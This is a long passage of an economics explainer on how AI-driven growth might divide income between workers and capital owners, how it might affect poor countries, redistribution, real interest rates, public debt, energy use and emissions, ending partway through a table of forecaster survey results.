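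| Growth per person with AI (% a year) | Labour share that matches pay without AI after ten years (%) | Labour share that matches today's pay after ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 37 |
| 7 | 37 | 31 |
| 10 | 28 | 23 |
| 15 | 18 | 15 |

These figures are totals, so some workers could lose their jobs while others' pay doubled. Most people also own little capital to make up for lower pay. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of all company shares.

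### A model of the United States in 2030

Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that sells AI, modelled three scenarios for how AI might affect the division of income in the United States by 2030. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and their paper does not represent the company's views.

The model treats the economy as a set of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so work that AI cannot do becomes a bottleneck. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It affects all other workers, from electricians to cleaners, indirectly.

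Five inputs describe AI in each scenario:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' tasks that AI can affect (%) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| How often AI is used for those tasks (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain when AI is used (%) | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one (%) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

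Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of tasks done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The starting value for mid-2026 is 1.4 percent. The results for the start of 2030 follow, where "above" means higher than in the same economy without AI.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year (%) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| GDP (% above) | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
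| Total labour income (% above) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Total capital income (% above) | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |
| Labour share (%) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Pay in cognitive jobs (% above) | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Pay in other jobs (% above) | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Unemployment, all workers (%) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (%) | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

In the extreme scenario, almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, even though the economy is a third larger.

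Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran their answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI.

### Why total pay barely rises

In the extreme scenario, AI replaces workers in 27 percent of their tasks, and all the pay for those tasks goes to capital, however small the cost saving. This alone would cut labour's share of income from 60 to 43.8 percent.

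Two other effects partly offset each other. Baumol's cost disease shifts spending towards the tasks people still do, which adds back 5.3 points. But firms want more machines and computing than investors have supplied, so capital becomes more expensive to use, which takes away 3.9 points. In the model's formula,

$$s_L = 1-\left[0.4 + 0.6\times 0.27\times e^{-0.5\times 0.8}\right]e^{0.5\times 0.145} \approx 0.45,$$

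where 0.4 is capital's original share of income, 0.8 is the logarithm of the productivity gain and 0.145 is the logarithm of the rise in the cost of capital.

Capital income rises so much because there is 56 percent more capital and each unit earns about 16 percent more. The average wage rises 9.7 percent, but so many people are out of work that total pay hardly changes.

Pay outside cognitive work rises because a larger economy needs more wiring, building and cleaning, which AI in this model cannot do. If workers could change occupations instantly, cognitive and non-cognitive workers would earn the same. But a former manager needs time to become an electrician. In the extreme scenario, workers searching for a job in the other group are only 4 percent as effective as when searching in their own, compared with 17 percent in normal times.

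AI can harm cognitive workers through lower pay or fewer jobs, depending on how quickly wages adjust. If pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, it would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent would be unemployed. The main version of the scenario assumes that pay makes half of the remaining adjustment each year.

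### What the model leaves out

Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model assumes someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. With unemployment near 12 percent in the extreme scenario, people could spend much less. Because the model leaves this out, the scenario probably overstates GDP and understates job losses.

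Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics. Capable robots could raise growth further, but they would also compete with the electricians and builders whose pay rises by a third in the extreme scenario. Robotics is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. They also leave out government responses, recessions, financial crises and catastrophic risks from AI.

The model does not follow individual workers either. Someone who moves to the other group of occupations immediately earns that group's full wage. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, according to research the paper cites.

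Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the model, lists criticisms from outside economists. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario only a thought experiment. Others thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, so nearly all of the growth comes from automation and the extra capital it attracts.

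### If capital keeps up, wages rise

In the standard long-run model, high returns lead investors to build more machines until returns fall back to normal. Workers then receive the whole productivity gain. With a starting labour share of 60 percent,

$$0.6 \times \text{wage growth} + 0.4 \times \text{growth in the cost of capital} \approx \text{productivity gain}.$$

If the cost of using capital does not change, all of the gain goes into wages. Each 1 percent rise in that cost lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent.

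The table shows the extreme scenario again with different assumptions about how readily investors supply capital. The first column gives the percentage rise in the capital stock for each 1 percent rise in what capital earns.

| Response of capital | GDP (% above) | Average wage (% above) | Net return on capital (% a year) | Labour share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3 | −9.2 | 10.3 | 41.2 |
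| 3 (main version) | 32.4 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 45.2 |
| 6 | 37.2 | 18.3 | 7.5 | 46.9 |
| Unlimited | 43.3 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 49.1 |

The same AI can therefore lower average wages by 9 percent or raise them by 30 percent. Korinek and colleagues chose a value of 3 because companies can raise money for data centres around the world and build them in a year or two. This assumption is more generous than five years of saving at historical rates would imply.

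Workers do worst when AI replaces many of them without being much more productive than they were. Suppose AI spreads as in the substantial scenario, but nine tenths of its use replaces workers, it creates no new tasks for people, and capital is scarce. GDP then rises 7.2 percent, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

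The long-run result also requires that people still have useful work to do. With full automation, a worker could earn no more than the cost of having a machine do the same job. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that inequality would then probably keep rising, leaving the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors far richer than everyone else.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* replies that the labour share falls to zero only under extreme assumptions. One is that machines can perfectly replace people in every task. The other is that capital keeps growing faster than labour forever, which requires the return on capital always to exceed the cost of wear plus the return savers demand for waiting. In the second case, people would still earn wages, but they would be tiny compared with income from capital.

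### Engels' pause in industrial Britain

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that British workers waited decades to benefit much from the Industrial Revolution. Output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose only 12 percent. Friedrich Engels described the hardship of English workers in 1845, just as the pattern was changing. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent.

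| | Growth of output per worker (% a year) | Growth of real wages (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–30 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–60 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

In Allen's main estimates, the labour share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share rose from 20 to more than 40 percent, partly at the expense of landowners. Estimates in the prices of the time show a smaller fall in the labour share, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841.

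Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. New technology and growing cities needed machines, housing and roads, and extra workers were a poor substitute for them. Most workers could not afford to save, so landlords and capitalists, who saved about a fifth of their profits, provided the money for investment. The return on capital rose from around 10 percent to more than 20 percent. High profits paid for more investment, and once there was enough capital, wages rose along with productivity. Scarce capital also holds down wages in Anthropic's model, but Britain took about half a century to overcome the shortage.

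Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain for making food expensive, so that wages bought less. Gregory Clark goes further and argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, which would make workers the main winners. Allen does not find Clark's figures convincing.

Crafts (2022) challenges this account in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*. Using newer data, Crafts also finds that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages, but that the labour share changed little. Both can be true if the prices of what workers bought rose faster than the prices of what they made. A weaver could receive the same share of the value of the cloth and still be no better off because bread had become more expensive.

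Crafts's figures also show a smaller gap between growth in wages and growth in output per worker. From 1770 to 1820, wages rose 12 percent and output per worker 16 percent, according to ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank. Crafts concludes that this period is not a good example of rapid labour-saving technology badly reducing the labour share. On this view, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

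In Allen's version of the pause, British real wages grew about 30 percent as fast as output per worker from 1780 to 1840. If output per worker grew 10 percent a year and wages lagged in the same proportion, wages would still grow almost 3 percent a year, but the labour share would fall from 60 to about 31 percent within ten years.

### The broad gains of 1950–73

The post-war boom shows that fast growth can raise most people's incomes. Median American family income, adjusted for inflation, roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, and the poorest fifth of families gained at least as much in percentage terms as the richest fifth. Incomes also became more equal in Japan, where growth was much faster.

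One reason may be that the economy kept creating new work for people. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987. From 1987 to 2017, there was only about one new task for every two automated. Strong unions, high taxes on top incomes and wider schooling also helped spread the gains, so growth alone does not explain why they were widely shared.

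The American labour share fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, and in the substantial scenario it falls by almost as much in four years. The share reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60 percent in Anthropic's model, because measures of the labour share differ in what they count.

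The gains from AI-driven growth may be harder to share than those of the post-war boom. Japanese and European firms grew then by giving workers better machines and more productive jobs, whereas replacing workers with machines tends to lower the share of income that goes to labour. The more an economy's growth depends on replacing workers, the less we can learn from the years after 1950 about how it would divide the gains.

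### Would poor countries share in the growth?

A country can use AI heavily and keep only part of the benefit. Suppose AI lets a country's firms produce 20 billion dollars more, but they pay a foreign company 12 billion for the AI. The payment counts as an import, so GDP rises by only 8 billion. If the foreign company runs its data centres inside the country, more of the activity counts in local GDP, but the profits still belong to foreigners. Foreign-owned profits already make Ireland's GDP much larger than its residents' income.

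Ownership of the technology is concentrated in a few countries. The UN trade and development agency's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* found that 100 companies, mostly in the United States and China, carried out 40 percent of the world's business research and development. Countries without such companies would gain mostly as customers. They would benefit more if AI were mainly software, which companies can copy at little cost and sell more cheaply in poor countries, than if useful AI depended on expensive chips or robots, because companies could not lower their prices as much.

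The IMF expects rich countries to gain more at first. Its study *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. Poor countries would therefore face less disruption but also have fewer jobs in which AI could raise productivity. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) also accounted for differences in digital infrastructure, skills and access to technology, and found that AI's boost to growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation in poor countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

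A poor country could lose income. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Alonso, Berg and colleagues at the IMF modelled robots that closely replace workers. Rich countries adopt more robots because replacing a worker saves more where wages are higher. Higher returns in rich countries also draw investment away from poor countries, whose output falls for a time. If robots replace mainly unskilled workers, the prices of poor countries' exports fall, and the loss can be permanent. This result is theoretical and depends on machines being able to do physical work.

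Such robots would also make it harder for poor countries to escape poverty the way Japan, South Korea and China did. If robots in rich countries could make goods more cheaply, low wages would attract fewer factories.

The scarcity that raises electricians' pay in Anthropic's model would not directly help most workers in poor countries, because an electrician in Lagos cannot wire a house in Chicago without moving there. Some countries would gain by selling copper, energy or food to a fast-growing world economy, though the benefits would depend on who owned the mines and land. AI could also ease poor countries' shortages of skilled workers.

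### Ownership, taxes and transfers

Society does not automatically compensate people who lose from new technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* explains that everyone would share the gains if people could insure themselves against an invention before knowing whom it would hurt. Nobody can buy such insurance, so making everyone better off generally requires redistribution.

In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to what it would have been without AI. That is about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off than without AI. Korinek and colleagues say there is no precedent for transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

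Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks they overstate the difficulty. Older accountants can retire, and young people can train for other jobs, so not every lost job requires someone to change careers. This helps more over a decade than over a few years. If working lives last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. At that rate, retirements could absorb the extreme scenario's 21.5 percent fall in cognitive employment in about nine years, but in the scenario the fall takes only three and a half.

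Tabarrok also points out that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain once paid slave owners compensation worth roughly 5 percent of GDP. Both cases show that governments can find large sums quickly. But the American benefits were an emergency measure and the British compensation was a one-time payment to a politically powerful group, whereas displaced workers might need support every year.

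Growth makes the overall transfer to workers easier to afford. In a scenario that Marginal Revolution bases on Dario Amodei's views, the economy grows 10 percent a year for ten years and the labour share falls to 22.9 percent. A transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would keep total labour income where it would have been without AI. That figure excludes any further transfers between workers, which make up nearly all of the 9 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

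Governments would also need to change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note that advanced economies rely mainly on taxing labour income, so revenue could fall just as more people needed help. Tabarrok suggests shifting taxes from labour to consumption. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, replacing a dollar of labour tax with a dollar of consumption tax saves them 55 cents. But owners who reinvest most of their profits consume little, which raises workers' share of consumption. If that share were 60 percent, workers would save only 40 cents.

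Taxing capital income directly would reach those profits. In the extreme scenario, a 25 percent tax on the extra capital income would raise about 2.7 trillion dollars a year, or 7,800 dollars for each American. But such a tax could discourage investment, and wages in the model rise most when capital expands freely.

Wider ownership would give people part of the gains without a new tax each year. A government could buy shares in AI companies and data centres and pay the returns to its citizens. It could also buy foreign shares, as Norway does with its oil money, so even a country without AI companies could receive some of their profits. But buying shares takes money, which poor countries have least of, and works best before investors have bid up the price.

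Without wider ownership of capital, AI could make wages more equal but wealth less equal. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) finds that AI could narrow wage gaps by replacing some high-paid work. But high-paid workers also own more capital, so rising returns would help make up for their lost pay, while low-paid workers would gain little from those returns.

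## Interest rates, public debt and energy use under fast growth

If investors expected 10 percent growth, interest rates would probably rise before the growth arrived. Higher rates would make government debts harder to service and raise the cost of the power stations that a fast-growing economy needs.

### Why real interest rates would rise

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and some would rather borrow against their future income. At the same time, firms want more money for data centres and factories. Borrowers then have to offer lenders more. Economists describe the savers' side of this with the Ramsey rule:

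$$r = \rho + \theta g.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, $\rho$, is how much people discount the future simply because it comes later, including the chance that they will not live to see it. The parameter $\theta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

If $\theta$ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. At 10 percent growth, consumption doubles in about seven years, so a saver who gives up a dollar today wants at least two dollars back by then. That takes a return of 10 percent a year, and impatience adds about another point. The table shows the real interest rate for several values of $\theta$, with $\rho$ at 1 percent.

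| Growth per person (% a year) | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 30 | 16 | 31 | 61 |

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the middle column as its benchmark. The paper adds that fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have no reason to save. So high rates alone would not show whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe.

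### Do real rates follow expected growth?

Chow and colleagues tested the rule with inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are real interest rates because their payments rise with consumer prices. They used data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, starting in 1985 at the earliest. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years also tended to be higher. Because the periods overlap and the four economies move together, the data provide much less evidence than the same number of independent data points would.

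They also compared real rates with professional forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. When they compared changes in the two instead of levels, their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. At 0.53, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent would add about 4 points to real rates, half as much as in their benchmark. This extrapolates far beyond the data, in which expected growth varied by only a few points.

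Expected growth also explained little of the variation in interest rates, accounting for at most about a quarter of the differences and only 1 to 10 percent of the changes over time. A large jump in expected growth might still have a noticeable effect on rates, but other causes could easily hide the effect of a small one.

### What bond prices can reveal about AI

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the rule in reverse, to infer from interest rates what investors expected from AI. In their model, the economy grows 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives, which brings a 15 percent chance of human extinction and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent. The table shows how much the prospect of such AI would raise today's 30-year real interest rate.

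| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual 30-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, below even the 2.8 percent that the model gives without transformative AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either did not expect such AI within 30 years or were badly wrong. If they were wrong, anyone who recognized the mistake could profit by betting that rates would rise.

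The signal is much weaker for 10 percent growth. Suppose there is some chance that growth jumps to 10 percent at once and stays there for the whole life of a bond, and that it otherwise stays at 2 percent. With $\theta$ and $\rho$ at 1, real rates would rise by these amounts:

| Chance of 10% growth | Rise in the 10-year rate (points) | Rise in the 30-year rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
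| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 8.1 | 8.1 |

A 20 percent chance of three decades of 10 percent growth would raise the 30-year interest rate by less than one percentage point. A bond's fixed payment is worth more to people if growth is slow and they end up poorer, so that outcome has more weight in the bond's price. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect 10 percent growth, but investors may still consider it a serious possibility.

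### Real rates in 2026

American real interest rates have risen a lot since 2022. The 10-year rate rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.95 percent on 3 December 2026, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75 percent in March, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Halperin still considered it within the normal historical range and far below what confident expectations of explosive growth would produce, but said that growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect in interest rates.

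In the model from *AGI and the EMH*, the rise in the 30-year rate since 2022 would match a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 if nothing else had changed. But consumer prices rose 4.1 percent in the year to October 2026, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates to slow inflation, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026).

Heavy borrowing is another likely cause. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs across major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade in August, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Brooks (2026) blames government deficits in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term American yields hardly moved, though they should have dropped if the AI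 build-out had been keeping them high. One week is limited evidence, and yields did fall during an earlier sell-off in October. MarketWatch attributes that fall to investors rushing into safe assets.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, estimated the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. This rate has risen about 1 percentage point since 2020. To look more systematically for the cause, they added up the rate's movements around important news. News about government budgets explained about 20 percent of the rise. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around major AI releases. They call the rise a puzzle.

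Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found that yields fell around the dates of 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. The Ramsey rule would predict rising yields if good news about AI meant faster growth for everyone.

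### How fast growth and low rates could go together

Uncertainty can hold rates down, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. With variance $v$ in growth, the rule becomes

$$r = \rho + \theta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 v.$$

If $\theta$ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, uncertainty lowers the real rate by 2 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi find little sign that uncertainty explains the falls in rates around AI releases.

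Unequal gains are a more serious problem for the rule. Chow and colleagues expected them to make only a modest difference, because the richest investors have the most influence on asset prices and would want to spend some of their future wealth early. But in a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The rate falls because workers who expect AI to take their jobs, and who cannot invest in risky assets, save heavily in safe ones, as The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* explains.

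An earlier model by Maresca gave one-year interest rates of 10 to 16 percent, because people in it compete to own assets before AI labour becomes the main source of income, and borrowers have to pay more to attract their money. Maresca regards the two results as the ends of the plausible range. They differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about which assets households can buy. If most households can buy shares that gain from the boom, they will not accept a low return on government bonds, but they may have to if they own little and can only put money in the bank.

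The rule also assumes that an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this might not happen if AI kept inventing new things worth buying, or if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. In either case people would keep saving, and rates could stay low throughout a boom.

Finally, investors may fail to see the boom coming. Chow and colleagues think this unlikely, since a mistake of 3 percentage points in long-term rates would leave at least 1 trillion dollars of potential profit in the Treasury market alone. But a bet on higher rates could lose money for many years before it paid off, which would discourage even investors who were sure they were right. And companies building data centres are betting on faster growth than bond yields imply.

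### When growth shrinks public debt

Governments often hope to grow out of their debts. Whether they can depends on the interest rate as well as on growth. Let $d$ be public debt as a share of GDP, $g$ the growth rate of total GDP and $p$ the government's deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP. Then

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{1+r}{1+g}\,d_t + p.$$

If $p$ is zero, the debt ratio falls only when growth exceeds the interest rate. The table starts with debt at 100 percent of GDP, close to the American level. MarketWatch puts the Treasury market at 32 trillion dollars, and American GDP is about the same.

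| Growth (% a year) | Real interest rate (%) | Debt after 10 years, no deficit before interest (% of GDP) | Debt after 10 years, deficit of 3% of GDP before interest (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 110 | 142 |
| 11 | 0 | 35 | 55 |
| 10 | 3 | 52 | 75 |
| 10 | 6 | 69 | 95 |
| 10 | 11 | 109 | 141 |
| 10 | 21 | 259 | 307 |

The first row resembles the United States in late 2026. Growth is five times as fast in the fifth row, but the debt ratio ends up almost the same. When $\theta$ is 1, the interest rate exceeds growth per person by $\rho$ however fast the economy grows, so faster growth doesn't lower the debt ratio in the long run. It does lower the ratio if $\theta$ is well below 1, as the estimates from bond data suggest, or if rates fall as in Maresca's second model. If $\theta$ is 2, a boom could be ruinous for a government that did not cut its deficit.

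A surprise boom would at first reduce public debt relative to GDP, because governments pay fixed rates on much of their existing debt. Suppose growth jumps to 10 percent, and the average rate on the debt rises in equal steps from 3 percent in the first year to 11 percent in the fifth. If the government runs no deficit before interest, its debt falls from 100 to 86 percent of GDP in four years and then starts to rise slowly. Bondholders lose money because bonds that pay 3 percent fall in value when new ones pay 11 percent.

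The deficit could also grow if AI shifted income from workers to owners of capital. Suppose a government collects 30 percent of wages but only 15 percent of capital income. With a labour share of 60 percent, it raises 24 percent of GDP. If the labour share falls to 45 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, revenue falls to about 22 percent of GDP. Adding this lost revenue to the deficit each year would leave debt at 114 percent of GDP after ten years in the fourth row of the table, instead of 95.

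Revenue would still be more than twice as large in absolute terms, because GDP would have grown 2.6-fold. A government that let its spending grow only 5 percent a year could easily pay down its debt. Limiting spending growth to that rate would be politically difficult if many people had lost their jobs. The pay of nurses and teachers would also probably rise with the rest of the economy if AI could not do their work.

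### Energy use that doubles every nine years

Economies usually need a little less energy each year for every unit of GDP. If GDP grows 10 percent a year and energy per unit of GDP falls 2 percent, energy use grows by

$$1.10 \times 0.98 - 1 = 7.8 \text{ percent a year.}$$

| GDP growth (% a year) | Doubling time of energy use if energy per unit of GDP falls 2% a year | If it falls 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
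| 3 | 74 years | energy use falls |
| 7 | 15 years | 26 years |
| 10 | 9 years | 13 years |
| 30 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |

If energy use grew 7.8 percent a year, it would be more than nine times as large after 30 years. World energy use grew between 4 and 5 percent a year during the post-war boom and has grown a little under 2 percent a year since 1973. If GDP grew 10 percent a year, energy use per unit of GDP would have to fall 9 percent a year to keep total energy use constant.

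Data centres would account for a small part of the growth in electricity demand. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that their electricity use will reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, about double the 485 terawatt-hours of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so growth of 7.8 percent would add about 2,400 terawatt-hours in the first year, nearly five times what data centres are expected to add in five years.

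Countries have expanded their power supply this quickly before. American electricity generation grew 7.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, rising from about 330 to 1,860 terawatt-hours. China's generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, mostly with coal. Both countries could buy fuel and equipment from abroad, which the world as a whole could not do.

A worldwide expansion would need far more factories for power equipment. The world installed roughly 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, which can produce about 740 terawatt-hours a year. Supplying 2,400 terawatt-hours of growth with solar power alone would take more than three times as many panels in the first year, and 7.8 percent more each year after that. Factories can expand quickly, but long power lines in the United States and Europe often take about a decade to plan and build. The International Energy Agency finds that grid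 delays and shortages of power equipment are already limiting data centres, and that projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

High interest rates would make clean power more expensive. Almost all the cost of a solar farm or nuclear plant comes before it produces anything. Repaying that cost over 30 years takes 5.1 percent of it each year at a real interest rate of 3 percent, but 11.5 percent at a real rate of 11 percent. The electricity would cost more than twice as much, unless AI made the plants cheaper to build. The cost of gas power would rise less, because much of it is fuel, which operators buy as they use it.

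Fast growth also limits how much of the demand for materials such as copper and steel recycling can meet. If copper use grows 9 percent a year and products containing copper last 20 years, the products that wear out this year contain only 18 percent of the copper the economy now needs. More than four fifths must then come from mines, even if all the old copper is recycled. At 2 percent growth, recycling could supply two thirds.

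### The ecological objection

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. They doubt that economies can grow quickly without using more energy and materials. They also expect a rebound effect to offset some of the savings from better technology, because when a factory becomes more efficient, its products get cheaper and people buy more of them. They therefore propose capping total resource use and having rich countries aim for well-being instead of GDP growth.

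GDP measures the value of output rather than its physical quantity, so an economy can grow by producing better medicine, software and education, and it can run on clean power. But for the whole economy to grow 10 percent a year while its energy-intensive half grew 3 percent, the other half would have to grow 17 percent. Baumol's cost disease makes that hard to sustain, because people tend to spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever AI makes cheap. The main argument for such fast growth also relies on machines building more machines, which takes energy and metal.

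In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) estimate how AI would affect emissions by adding it to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate. They compare a future in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with one in which it is more like a new industrial revolution. The results below assume that climate policy stays weak.

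| | No AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person in 2100 (% a year) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Extra warming by 2100 (°C) | | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of AI's economic gains that climate costs cancel | | about a fifth | about a quarter |

In the faster scenario, total warming reaches 4.2°C. Computing and the equipment it needs add about twice as much to emissions as growth in the rest of the economy does. AI also helps cut emissions elsewhere, but it would have to lower the world's emissions per unit of GDP by about 90 percent to offset its own effect.

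Climate policy greatly changes the result. With the best carbon tax in the model, climate costs cancel only about 1 percent of AI's gains in the faster scenario, and with a 2°C limit on warming, about 3 percent. The 2°C limit also makes it worth investing more in AI, because climate damage would otherwise reduce the returns. These results support the view that a much richer world could afford to protect the climate, but they depend on governments choosing to do so and on clean technology being available at the costs that DICE assumes.

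Even the faster scenario is far short of 10 percent growth. Ye and colleagues note that Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took 26 years to cut emissions per unit of GDP by an amount comparable to the 90 percent above, or about 8.5 percent a year. If the world matched that pace while its economy grew 10 percent a year, emissions would rise slightly every year, but they need to fall to about zero to stop the warming.

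Even with clean power, growth in energy use would face a limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today that heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with roughly 3 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. If energy use grew 7.8 percent a year, the heat would reach 3 watts in a little under 60 years. Nuclear power, including fusion, would add to this heat as coal does, but solar and wind mostly would not, since they capture energy that would have turned into heat anyway.

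## What forecasters expect and what the data show so far

Most economists expect the American economy to grow about 2.5 percent a year well into the 2040s, even though they also expect AI to become much more capable by 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or on AI policy. Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate predictions, mostly from forecasting tournaments.

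### Growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Respondents first estimated the chances of three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI helps people with their work and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and costs no more than they do. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

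Respondents then forecast growth, both overall and assuming rapid AI progress. The table gives the median forecasts in percent a year.

| | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | With rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
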